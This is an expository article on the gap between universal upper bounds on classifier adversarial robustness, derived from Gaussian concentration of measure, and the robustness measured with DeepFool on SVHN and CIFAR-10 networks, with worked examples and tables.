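# The gap between theoretical upper bounds on adversarial robustness and the measured robustness of neural networks, and what it implies for quantum classifiers

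## What the bound and the measurement each say

A very small, deliberately chosen change to an image can alter how a neural network classifies it. Theorems put an upper limit on how large a change any classifier could withstand on a given kind of data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, calculated such a limit for two sets of small photographs and found that the networks they tested were about 11 to 500 times less robust than the limit allowed.

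In *Robust in Practice*, Liao, Convy and colleagues (2021) derived a similar limit for quantum classifiers, which work on quantum states. They cited a shortfall of "one or two orders of magnitude" for classical classifiers and left it to future work to find out how far quantum models fall below the quantum limit.

The theoretical limit follows from a theorem about the data and does not depend on any particular network. The measured robustness comes from running a search algorithm against specific trained networks.

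### Perturbations and distance

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An image is represented as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three if the image is in colour), so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to move the point across a boundary. Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in the early 2010s (recounted in *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Finding such a change takes little computation, but random noise rarely produces one unless it is large.

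Suppose a two-pixel image has brightness values 0.6 and 0.8, and a classifier adds 3 times the first value to 4 times the second and labels the image "bright" if the total is at least 4.5. The total is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.0, so the label is "bright". The decision boundary is the line where the total equals 4.5. Lowering the two pixels by 0.06 and 0.08 brings the image to that line, and any further step in the same direction flips the label.

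The usual measure of such a change is the l2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For this change it is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.1. No shorter change reaches the line, so the robustness of this image under this classifier is 0.1. The length needed to reach the line depends on the direction of the change. Dimming only the first pixel requires lowering it by about 0.167, and raising the first pixel by 0.04 while lowering the second by 0.03 leaves the total unchanged.

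### Lower bounds, attacks and upper bounds

A linear rule like this one has a simple formula for the distance to the boundary, but a deep network does not, and no known algorithm for finding the exact distance stays fast as the network grows. Researchers therefore bound the distance from above and below. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the two bounds, each for one input and one classifier.

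A lower bound on robustness, often called a certificate, is a proof that no change below a certain size can flip the classifier's answer. If the score cannot change faster than some known rate, that size is the margin divided by the rate. In the two-pixel example, the weights are 3 and 4, so the total cannot move by more than 7 per unit of distance. The margin is 0.5, so no change shorter than 0.5/7, about 0.071, can flip the answer. This certificate is correct but pessimistic, because the true maximum rate is 5. For deep networks, multiplying together the maximum rates of all the layers usually gives a certificate too small to be useful. More careful methods do better. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports certificates within a factor of two to three of the exact distance on small networks.

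From above comes attack. An attack is an algorithm that looks for a perturbation that works, and when it finds one of length 0.167 it has shown that the boundary is no farther away than 0.167. It has not shown that the boundary isn't closer. For one image and one network, then, the order is

certified lower bound ≤ true robustness ≤ distance at which an attack succeeds,

which in the example reads 0.071 ≤ 0.1 ≤ 0.167. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, a point that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, make the basis of their evaluation method.

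How much an attack overestimates depends on the attack and the network. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, checked a strong attack against proved minimum distances on a network of fewer than 100 hidden units, trained to read handwritten digits. On average the proved minimum was within about 12% of what the attack had found, though in many single cases it was 30% or 40% shorter. (They measured distance in two norms other than l2.)

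The third quantity is the upper bound that holds for every classifier. Papers on attacks often call the attack distance an "upper bound" too, but that one concerns a single image and a single network. A universal bound cannot concern a single image, because one can always draw the boundaries of some classifier far away from any image one cares to name. What no one can do, if the theorem's assumptions hold, is keep the boundaries far from nearly all images at once. So the bound always comes with a share of inputs attached: whatever the classifier, at least a quarter of the images, say, lie within a certain distance of its boundary. (A classifier that gives the same answer to everything has no boundary and never flips. The theorems exclude it through conditions on how much of the data each label may cover.)

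The universal bound, like the attack distance, lies to the right of the true robustness on the line. Either of the two could be larger, because a poor enough attack could give a distance beyond what any classifier can achieve. In the measurements of Fawzi and colleagues, the attack distances were far below the bound. Since attack distances can only overestimate the true robustness, those networks fall short of the computed limit by at least the measured gap.

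The gap may be larger than the 2018 figures indicate. They were measured with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as if it were linear near the current image and steps towards the closest boundary. *AttackBench* (2024) grades attacks from 0 to 100 by how close they come to the shortest perturbations found by any attack in its pool. Three implementations of DeepFool scored between 0.8 and 27.1 on two of its test models. These scores suggest that the 2018 figures overstate robustness, but they come from other networks and so don't show by how much.

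A low upper bound on robustness proves that all networks are fragile, but a high one does not show how robust any of them is. If the bound is one tenth of an image's length, a network can still fail under a perturbation of one ten-thousandth of that length.

### Percentiles and normalisation

Robustness varies from image to image, so a full description of a network's robustness is a curve. Scionis and colleagues plot the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly as the permitted perturbation grows. A percentile is one point on such a curve. If we sort 1,000 images from least to most robust, the 25th percentile is roughly the robustness of the 250th image, which is the distance within which an attacker can flip the classification of a quarter of the images.

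Reporting the 25th percentile follows naturally from the theorem, which gives the minimum share of images that an attacker can flip at each perturbation size. Setting that share to 25% gives the corresponding size. The other three quarters of the images may be much more robust, so the gap between bound and measurement may be different at the median. A single point is also a limited summary of a curve. When Scionis and colleagues changed the perturbation size at which they ranked defended networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 17 of the networks moved by at least five places under the l2 norm.

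Raw l2 distances are also hard to interpret because they grow with the number of pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each number by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 0.55, which is only 2% of the length of a uniform mid-grey image of that size (27.7). Normalised robustness is robustness divided by the average length of an image, so 0.10 means a tenth of a typical image's length. For the grey image, this would allow every value to change by 0.05 at once. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their results limit the length of a perturbation, not its visibility to a person.

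### Generated images, and where the perturbed image may lie

A statement about a quarter of all images requires a probability distribution over images, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of natural photographs. Fawzi and colleagues instead use a generator, a function that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. In their experiments, the generator was a trained neural network, and each latent vector had 100 numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve). A theorem about that distribution carries over to images as long as the generator is smooth, meaning that nearby latent vectors give similar images. People who build generators want this property anyway, and often demonstrate it by moving in a straight line through the latent space, the space of all latent vectors, and showing that the images change gradually.

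Given a generator, there are three ways to measure robustness, which differ in where the perturbed image may lie and where the distance is measured. A toy generator from the same paper makes them easy to compare. It maps a single latent number z to the point (cos 2πz, sin 2πz), so all its "images" lie on the unit circle. Suppose a classifier labels each point "left" or "right" according to which half of the circle it is in, and consider the rightmost point, (1, 0), which comes from z = 0.

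- In-distribution robustness requires the perturbed image to be an output of the generator as well. The nearest points of the circle with the other label are at the top and the bottom, at a straight-line distance of √2, about 1.41.
- Unconstrained robustness lets the perturbed image be anything. Suppose the classifier also happens to answer "left" everywhere more than 1.05 from the centre. No data lie out there, so it makes no mistake on the data by doing this, yet a push of just over 0.05 outwards now flips the answer.
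- Latent-space robustness is the distance between the latent vectors. Moving z from 0 to 0.25 takes the image to the top of the circle, so the value is 0.25.

In-distribution and unconstrained robustness are both distances in image space, so they can be compared directly. Unconstrained robustness is never larger than in-distribution robustness, because an attacker who may use any image may also use a generated one. An upper bound on in-distribution robustness is therefore also an upper bound on unconstrained robustness, which is what most work on adversarial examples measures. The latent-space value is in different units and is normalised by dividing it by the average length of a latent vector, which is just under 10 for 100 dimensions. Its advantage is that its bound needs no assumption about how smooth the generator is.

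### A changed answer and a wrong answer

All of these definitions concern whether the classifier's answer changes, not whether the new answer is wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) separate the two in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Prediction-change risk is the probability that the classifier gives a different label to some point within a given distance of a random input. Error-region risk is the probability that it gives an incorrect label to some point within that distance. The two risks agree if the classifier labels the original input correctly and the true label is the same for every point within that distance. It is often fair to assume this for slightly altered photographs, but not in general.

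The difference can be very large. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that read a string of random bits and answer "yes" when every bit on some list equals 1. Suppose the true rule checks 2 bits and a learned rule checks 100 others. An attacker has to alter about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but never needs to alter more than 3 to make that answer wrong. Conversely, a classifier that is correct everywhere has infinite robustness in the error-region sense, because no perturbation can produce an error, but its answer may still correctly change after a tiny perturbation if the input was close to a real boundary between classes.

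Prediction change is easier to measure than error because it doesn't require true labels for perturbed inputs, which nobody has. Fawzi and colleagues could therefore use automatically generated images without labelling them. Liao and colleagues chose the same definition, although earlier work on quantum classifiers had used error regions. They argue that it is hard even to define a mistake on an image that no longer corresponds to a photograph of a real scene. Benchmarks of trained networks mostly report a measure between the two, robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation up to a fixed size.

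The theorems differ in the same way. Diochnos and colleagues prove limits on error-region robustness, and their proof applies only to a classifier that already errs on some fraction of inputs, such as 1%. Fawzi and colleagues prove a limit on robustness to prediction change, which doesn't depend on the classifier making errors. Their limit would apply even to a perfect classifier, and to human vision, if natural images came from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space.

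## How an upper bound for every classifier is derived

Fawzi and colleagues prove their upper bound in latent space, where they know the distribution exactly, and then extend it to images. The proof uses concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) defines a space as concentrated if most of its points lie close to any set that holds at least half of the probability.

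The 100-dimensional latent vectors behave this way. Their average length is just under 10, and two random ones are typically about 14 apart. The set of all vectors whose first number is negative holds half of the probability. A vector outside this set can enter it by changing only its first number, which is rarely large. The vectors in the set or within a distance of 1 from it hold 84% of the probability. Extending the distance to 2, a fifth of a typical vector's length, raises this to 97.7%.

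### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

In ordinary space, the ball has the smallest surface of all bodies with a given volume. When the normal distribution replaces volume, the half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the smallest surface for a given probability, and no other shape reaches this minimum. Any set with half of the probability therefore grows at least as fast as a half-space with half of the probability. According to Yeh (2023), in *The Anisotropic Gaussian Isoperimetric Inequality and Ehrhard Symmetrization*, Sudakov, Tsirelson and Borell first studied the problem, starting from a similar theorem of Paul Lévy's about spheres.

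*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (2022) gives two equivalent forms of the result. One limits the size of a set's boundary, and the other limits how slowly the set can grow when we enlarge it. The proof about classifiers uses the second.

Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal number is at most a, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1.2816) = 0.9. We can write the probability of any set as Φ(a) for some a. *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) offers a helpful picture, in which a half-line ending at a, with the same probability, stands in for the set. The inequality is then:

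If a set has probability Φ(a), the points within distance t of it have probability at least Φ(a + t).

Enlarging the set by t moves the end of the half-line by at least t. For a half-space it moves by exactly t, because "first number at most a" becomes "first number at most a + t". Other shapes gain probability faster. In 100 dimensions, a ball around the origin that holds half of the probability has a radius of about 9.97. Adding 1 to the radius raises its probability to about 92%, compared with 84% for a half-space that also starts at half.

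The number of dimensions does not appear in the inequality. It matters only because the length of a typical vector grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions, while the distance needed to reach most of the space stays the same. A distance of 2 is a fifth of the typical length in 100 dimensions and a fiftieth in 10,000.

### From one class to all classes

A classifier that labels images also labels latent vectors, since each latent vector produces one image. For any class i of the K classes, the latent vectors of all the other classes form a set whose probability we can write as Φ(aᵢ).

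The inequality implies that the vectors in this set or within t of it together have probability at least Φ(aᵢ + t). Removing the set itself leaves the vectors in class i that have a differently labelled vector within distance t. Their total probability is at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ).

Every vector belongs to exactly one class, so we can add up these amounts without counting anything twice:

P(latent-space robustness ≤ t) ≥ the sum over all classes of [Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ)].

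The only facts about the classifier in this formula are the sizes of its classes. The shape of its decision boundaries plays no part.

The bound depends on the class sizes. With two equally likely classes, at least 68% of latent vectors lie within a distance of 1 of the other class. If one class has 99% of the probability and the other 1%, this minimum falls to about 9%. For a classifier that assigns every input to the same class, the minimum is zero because there is no other class to reach.

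Fawzi and colleagues also derive a simpler form for the case where no class holds more than half of the probability:

P(latent-space robustness ≤ t) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2).

The simpler form of the bound follows from a standard estimate of the tail of the normal distribution. Within each class, whatever its size, at least this fraction of the members lie within t of another class. At t = 2 the guaranteed share is 83%. The general formula gives 95% for two equal classes at the same distance, so the simpler form is looser. Below about t = 0.67 its right-hand side is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

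### The latent-space limit worked by hand

Both image data sets in the 2018 experiments have ten classes. If the classes are equally large, the other nine together hold 0.9 of the probability, so aᵢ = 1.2816 for every class. To find the distance within which an attacker can certainly change the label of a quarter of the latent vectors, we solve

10 · [Φ(1.2816 + t) − 0.9] = 0.25.

Dividing by 10 and adding 0.9 gives Φ(1.2816 + t) = 0.925. Since Φ(1.4395) = 0.925, t = 1.4395 − 1.2816 = 0.158. The average length of a latent vector in 100 dimensions is about 9.97, and dividing t by this length gives 0.016, the latent-space limit that Fawzi and colleagues report. The limit is the same for both data sets because the calculation uses no property of the photographs or the generator.

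The simpler form would have given t = 1.01 and a normalised limit of 0.10, more than six times the limit from the general formula. It is useful for seeing how quickly robustness declines, but the general formula is much better for comparison with measured values at the 25th percentile.

The same calculation for other numbers of equal classes gives these latent distances:

| Number of classes | Distance that suffices for 25% of vectors | Distance that suffices for 50% |
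|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.319 | 0.674 |
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.363 |
| 100 | 0.106 | 0.249 |
| 1,000 | 0.084 | 0.200 |

The limit is lower when there are more classes, because each class is smaller and its members cannot be as far from the other classes. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 only about halves the limit. Fawzi and colleagues note that the direction of this change agrees with experiments in which classifiers with more classes were less robust.

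### From latent vectors to images

The modulus of continuity ω measures how smooth the generator is. If two latent vectors are a distance t apart, their images are at most ω(t) apart.

Suppose a latent vector has a differently labelled neighbour within distance t. The two images then also have different labels, and they are at most ω(t) apart. The neighbour's image is an output of the generator, so the in-distribution robustness of the original image is at most ω(t). To get a statement about a chosen image distance η, we run the modulus backwards and use the latent distance ω⁻¹(η). This gives the main theorem:

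P(in-distribution robustness ≤ η) ≥ the sum over all classes of [Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(aᵢ)].

If no class holds more than half of the probability, the simpler form becomes

P(in-distribution robustness ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2).

The bound is easiest to interpret when the generator never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor L, its Lipschitz constant. Then ω(t) = L·t, and a perturbation of length 2L is enough to change the label of at least 83% of images. Whether 2L is small depends on the length of the images. If we scale them so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, about √d for d latent dimensions, then 2L is small when L is much less than √d. The theorem therefore implies severe fragility only when the latent space has many dimensions and the generator is smooth. Otherwise, the theorem still holds, but the bound may be too high to be informative.

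Fawzi and colleagues also allow the modulus to start above zero, so that the theory can cover images that fall into separate clusters, where a tiny step in latent space can make the image jump from one cluster to another. The theorem then provides no guarantee for perturbations shorter than that jump.

A variant of the argument covers two classifiers at once. Suppose they disagree on at most a share δ of the images. For each class, Fawzi and colleagues take the set of latent vectors that neither classifier puts in that class and enlarge it as before. If no class is too large, then for a share of at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ of the images, a single perturbation of length η changes both classifiers' answers. For two classifiers that disagree on 5% of images, the guaranteed share at ω⁻¹(η) = 2 is 73% instead of 83%. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that this explains why a perturbation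 made for one network often fools another.

### When a classifier can reach the limit

This upper bound is exact in at least one case, so it is not always far above what is achievable. In that case, the classifier divides the latent space into two halves by the sign of the first latent number, and the generator stretches every distance by exactly the amount that the modulus permits. An image then changes its label within distance η exactly when its first latent number is closer to zero than ω⁻¹(η). This has probability 2 · [Φ(ω⁻¹(η)) − 0.5], which is the value in the theorem.

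Both conditions are hard to meet, because a generator usually stretches some directions much more than others, and some regions more than others. The modulus measures the largest stretch, so the theorem's bound is larger than the perturbation most images would need to change class.

With ten classes, even a perfect generator would not make the bound exact. The proof treats each class as a half-space, but three or more half-spaces cannot fill a space without overlapping. Two half-spaces that do not overlap must have parallel boundaries and face away from each other, which leaves no room for a third. In *The Gaussian Double-Bubble and Multi-Bubble Conjectures* (2018), Milman and Neeman found the best division for several classes, meaning the one with the least total boundary. For three classes, the boundaries meet at angles of 120 degrees, and a similar arrangement is best for any number of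 classes up to one more than the number of dimensions. For more classes than that, the best division into equal parts is unknown, according to *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022).

For ten equal classes, the best arrangement has about 24% more boundary than the proof assumes, which suggests that the true latent-space limit is roughly a fifth lower than 0.016. This correction is minor compared with the gaps in image space, which are factors of 11 to 500.

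The shape of the boundaries can make a far larger difference. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard, in which the latent space is divided into cubes with sides of length 1 and cubes sharing a face always belong to different classes. Each class has half of the probability, as with the two half-spaces, but a vector is farther than η from the other class only if it is farther than η from its cube's faces in all d directions. The share of vectors within η of the other class is therefore at least 1 − (1 − η)ᵈ.

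In 100 dimensions, 63% of the checkerboard's vectors are within 0.01 of the other class, compared with 0.8% for the two half-spaces. A quarter of the checkerboard's vectors are within 0.0029 of the other class. For the half-spaces, that distance is 0.319, more than 100 times as far. A classifier can therefore fall two orders of magnitude short of the limit only because it splits the latent space into many disconnected regions. Because the checkerboard is an invented example, it does not by itself show that trained networks fall short for this reason.

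Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier should have flat boundaries in latent space. These boundaries can be curved in pixel space. Suppose a generator turns the latent pair (z₁, z₂) into a two-pixel image with values z₁ and z₂ + z₁². The rule "z₂ is at least 0" has a straight boundary in latent space. In pixel space, the same rule is "the second value is at least the square of the first", and its boundary is a parabola. Conversely, the rule "the second value is at least 1" has a straight boundary in pixel space but a curved one in latent space. A robust classifier would therefore have to undo the generator's bending.

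### Estimating the modulus

Calculating the image-space limit requires the modulus of an actual generator. Strictly defined, the modulus is the largest change anywhere in latent space, including regions that random vectors almost never reach. This maximum is impractical to compute for a neural network, and a few extreme regions could make the resulting bound too high to be useful.

Fawzi and colleagues use a probabilistic modulus, which need not hold for a share κ of the latent vectors. If the latent-space theorem guarantees a label change within distance t for a share p of the vectors, then at least a share p − κ of the images has an in-distribution robustness no greater than the modulus at t.

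For ten equal classes and t = 0.3, for instance, p is 43%. The target is 25%, so the calculation can ignore the 18% of vectors around which the generator's output changes the most. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a latent distance t and calculate how large a share of vectors may be ignored.
2. Draw random latent vectors. The experiments used 100 for each value of t.
3. For each one, search for the vector within distance t whose image differs most from the original image. The search is gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the difference fastest. For the house-number images, it ran for 1,000 steps.
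4. Sort the differences and take the value that only the permitted share exceeds.

Every choice of t gives a bound, so one can try several and keep the lowest. At t = 0.158 no vectors may be ignored, so the calculation must use the true maximum. A larger t allows more vectors to be ignored but also lets each image change further.

Unlike the 0.016 for latent space, this result is an unproven estimate. Gradient ascent can stop below the true maximum, which makes the calculated limit lower than the one the theorem supports. The real gap between the theorem's limit and the measured robustness would then be larger than reported. The small sample adds random error. If the true share of exceptions is 18%, the share in a sample of 100 typically differs from it by about 4 percentage points.

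Ignoring some vectors also doesn't correct for uneven stretching around the remaining ones. For each one, the search still picks the direction in which the image changes most, whether or not a decision boundary lies in that direction. Fawzi and colleagues doubt that the image-space bound is tight, because their smoothness assumption can be too cautious.

### Perturbed images that the generator cannot produce

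The limit also covers unconstrained robustness, where an attacker has many more images to choose from. Even so, a second theorem shows that no limit on unconstrained robustness valid for all classifiers can be less than half of this one.

The proof modifies an arbitrary classifier. For any input, the new classifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce and returns the original classifier's label for that image. It assigns the same labels to generated images as the original, so its accuracy and in-distribution robustness do not change.

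Let x be a generated image and x′ any input to which the new classifier gives a different label. Let y be the generated image closest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, y is at least as close to x′ as x is. By the triangle inequality, the distance from x to y is then at most twice the distance from x to x′. But y has a different label from x, so its distance from x is at least the in-distribution robustness of x. The distance from x to x′ is therefore at least half the in-distribution robustness of x.

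In the earlier example with the unit circle, an outward push of just over 0.05 changed the label of the rightmost point. The modified classifier moves every input to the nearest point of the circle before labelling it, so pushing the point outwards no longer changes its label. The shortest perturbation that changes the label now has length 1 and takes the point to the centre. The in-distribution robustness is 1.41, so the guarantee holds because 1 is greater than half of that, 0.71.

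Samangouei and colleagues had proposed a defence for real networks on the same principle, and Fawzi and colleagues cited it as a success. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Athalye and colleagues broke it in 2018, along with a series of other defences. The theorem requires the modified classifier to find the closest generated image exactly. The modification also does not change in-distribution robustness, so it cannot help a classifier that is already fragile on generated images.

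### Related limits for spheres, cubes and other spaces

Several groups derived such limits in 2018, using different assumptions about the data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (January 2018), which appeared a month before the paper by Fawzi and colleagues. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point comes from.

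The theorem uses a classifier's error rate to bound the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. For a given error rate, this average is largest when the errors form a single spherical cap, the counterpart of a half-space. In 500 dimensions, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of the inner sphere has an average distance of at most about 0.10, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

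Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three types. They measured the average distance only for networks whose error rate was high enough to estimate from a million samples, and it was always close to the theoretical optimum. The gap between bound and measurement nearly disappeared on this task, where the data distribution is simple and was known exactly, so a wide gap is not a general feature of neural networks. The comparison with photographs is imperfect, because this theorem concerns errors rather than changes of label. Its limit did not apply to one of the networks, which reached a perfect solution when it had enough training data.

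Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in September that concentration alone is enough to derive an upper bound, without an exact isoperimetric inequality. Suppose that enlarging any set with at least half of the probability by a distance b covers more than 99% of the space, and that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. Then more than half of all inputs must lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the inputs farther than b from every error would make up at least half of the probability. Enlarging that set by b would cover more than 99% of the space and so include an error, but every point in the set is more than b from any error. Since more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error, a second enlargement by b shows that more than 99% lie within 2b of one.

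This argument applies to many spaces, including inputs made of n independent parts, where changing a number of parts proportional to √n suffices. Its numerical constants are weaker than those from an isoperimetric inequality. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether the distribution of natural images is concentrated, so their theorem does not yet give a numerical bound for photographs.

Shafahi and colleagues, also in September, worked directly with pixel values between 0 and 1 and needed no generator. Their limit depends on how densely the images of a class crowd together, expressed as the highest probability density U relative to an even spread over all possible images. If the classifier assigns a class to no more than half of the possible images, the share of that class's images that it either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify with a perturbation of length ε is at least

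1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For random images, U is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 works on more than 99.9% of them. Real images are packed far more densely. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image could only fall in one half of its range, U would be 2^3072, and the theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, two thirds of the length of a uniform mid-grey image. If the images lie on a lower-dimensional surface within the space of pixels, U is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

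A thought experiment from the same paper shows that the number of pixels is not what makes images fragile. Shafahi and colleagues replace each pixel of a handwritten digit with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, which gives the image four times as many dimensions and twice the length. They prove that the perturbation needed to fool every classifier also exactly doubles, so its size relative to the length of the image stays the same.

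The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues also doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels. It depends on the generator's latent dimensions and smoothness, which researchers can choose or estimate, whereas nobody can measure U for natural photographs. Strictly, the limit applies only to images that the generator produces, although Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version for data that the generator only approximates.

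## The gap measured on SVHN and CIFAR-10

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with the robustness of six trained networks, three for each of two data sets. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of house numbers, and the task is to recognise the digit in the centre. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

For each data set, the researchers trained a DCGAN, an image generator trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. All the robustness measurements used images from these generators, not the original photographs.

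The SVHN networks were a small LeNet and two ResNets. The LeNet has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The ResNets have 18 and 101 layers, with shortcuts that let signals bypass some of them. The CIFAR-10 networks were a VGG network, which is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and two Wide ResNets, which have more filters per layer than ordinary ResNets. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained the second Wide ResNet on images perturbed to fool it, a method called adversarial training that they describe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

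### How DeepFool searches for a perturbation

Fawzi and colleagues computed the perturbations with the attack introduced in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which builds on the formula for the distance to a flat boundary. If a linear classifier's score is f above the threshold and its weights are w, a single step of −f·w/‖w‖² is the shortest change that reaches the boundary. In the earlier two-pixel example, the score was 0.5 above the threshold and the weights were 3 and 4, so the change is −(0.5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.06, −0.08).

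A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly:

1. At the current image, compute the score of every class and its gradient, which shows how the score responds to small changes in each pixel.
2. For each class other than the original label, estimate the distance to the boundary by treating the scores as linear.
3. Move the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
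4. Repeat until the label changes, and lengthen the total change by 2% so that the image ends up past the boundary.

The generator followed by the classifier is also a function with gradients, so the same algorithm can search for perturbations of latent vectors.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation. Suppose a classifier computes the score 1 − x − 4y² and changes its label when the score falls below zero. At the point (0, 0), the score has no slope in the y direction, so DeepFool moves along x and reaches the boundary at (1, 0), a distance of 1. The closest point of the boundary is about (0.125, 0.468), at a distance of 0.48. DeepFool overestimates the robustness here by a factor of about two because it moves only along x, while the boundary curves towards the starting point in the y direction.

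Errors of this size also occur on real networks. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports a test of DeepFool on an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet and CIFAR-10 photographs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, DeepFool's median perturbation had a length of 0.26, while the medians for six other attacks were between 0.09 and 0.13. One of the six was DDN, from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018). *AttackBench* ranks DDN first among l2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

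The size of the error probably depends on the network. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so the cosine of the angle between it and the boundary's normal should be 1. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured cosines for DeepFool of 0.89 on a LeNet, 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a Wide ResNet. DeepFool seems to find nearly the right direction on simple networks and a poor one on deep networks.

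### The published values

The two tables below show normalised robustness at the 25th percentile, with the upper bound for any classifier beside the values measured for each network.

**SVHN**

| | Upper bound | LeNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | – | 11% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Latent-space robustness | 0.016 | 0.0061 | 0.0061 | 0.0066 |
| In-distribution robustness | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
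| Unconstrained robustness | 0.36 | 0.0039 | 0.011 | 0.014 |

**CIFAR-10**

| | Upper bound | VGG | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | – | 5.5% | 3.9% | 16.0% |
| Latent-space robustness | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 |
| In-distribution robustness | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Unconstrained robustness | 0.10 | 0.00023 | 0.00020 | 0.0020 |

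The latent-space limit is the same for both data sets, but the image-space limit is 3.6 times as high for SVHN. This difference comes entirely from the generators. A latent step of a given size can change the SVHN generator's output more, relative to the length of a typical image, than it can change the CIFAR-10 generator's.

A normalised robustness of 0.00020, among the smallest values in the CIFAR-10 table, corresponds to a perturbation of length 0.0055 for the mid-grey image of length 27.7. Changing two of the image's 3,072 colour values by one brightness step each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, produces a perturbation of the same length. At the upper bound of 0.10, all 3,072 values could change by about 13 steps each.

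In latent space, the upper bound is 2.4 to 6.4 times the measured robustness. For in-distribution robustness, the ratio is 11 to 12 on SVHN and 12 to 21 on CIFAR-10. For unconstrained robustness, it is 26 to 92 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it is about 435 and 500 for the two ordinarily trained networks and 50 for the adversarially trained one.

The gap of "one or two orders of magnitude" that Liao and colleagues cite therefore fairly describes most of the image-space results. But the gap is closer to three orders of magnitude for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, and less than one in latent space.

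### Splitting the gap into three factors

The gap in unconstrained robustness is the product of three factors, which can be calculated from the published values:

- The latent factor is the latent-space limit divided by the measured latent-space robustness.
- The conversion factor compares how the limit and the measured value change between latent space and image space. On SVHN, the limit rises from 0.016 to 0.36, a factor of 22.5. For ResNet-101, the measured value rises from 0.0066 to 0.031, a factor of 4.7. The conversion factor is 22.5/4.7, or 4.8.
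- The off-distribution factor is the measured in-distribution robustness divided by the measured unconstrained robustness. It shows how much an attacker gains by using images that the generator cannot produce.

| Network | Latent factor | Conversion factor | Off-distribution factor | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (SVHN) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 92 |
| ResNet-18 (SVHN) | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 33 |
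| ResNet-101 (SVHN) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 26 |
| VGG (CIFAR-10) | 6.4 | 3.3 | 21 | 435 |
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 5.3 | 3.2 | 30 | 500 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained (CIFAR-10) | 4.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 50 |

Fawzi and colleagues did not make this split, which is only arithmetic on percentiles. The image at the 25th percentile in latent space may not be the one at the 25th percentile in image space, so the factors describe each network's overall results but cannot explain why any single image is fragile.

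The latent factor indicates how much decision boundary a network has in latent space. The share of latent vectors within a short distance of the boundary is roughly that distance times the amount of boundary, where each piece of boundary is weighted by the density of latent vectors around it. A latent factor of 5.3 therefore means the Wide ResNet has about five times as much boundary as the theorem's minimum. The factor does not show whether the boundary is one wrinkled surface or encloses many separate regions.

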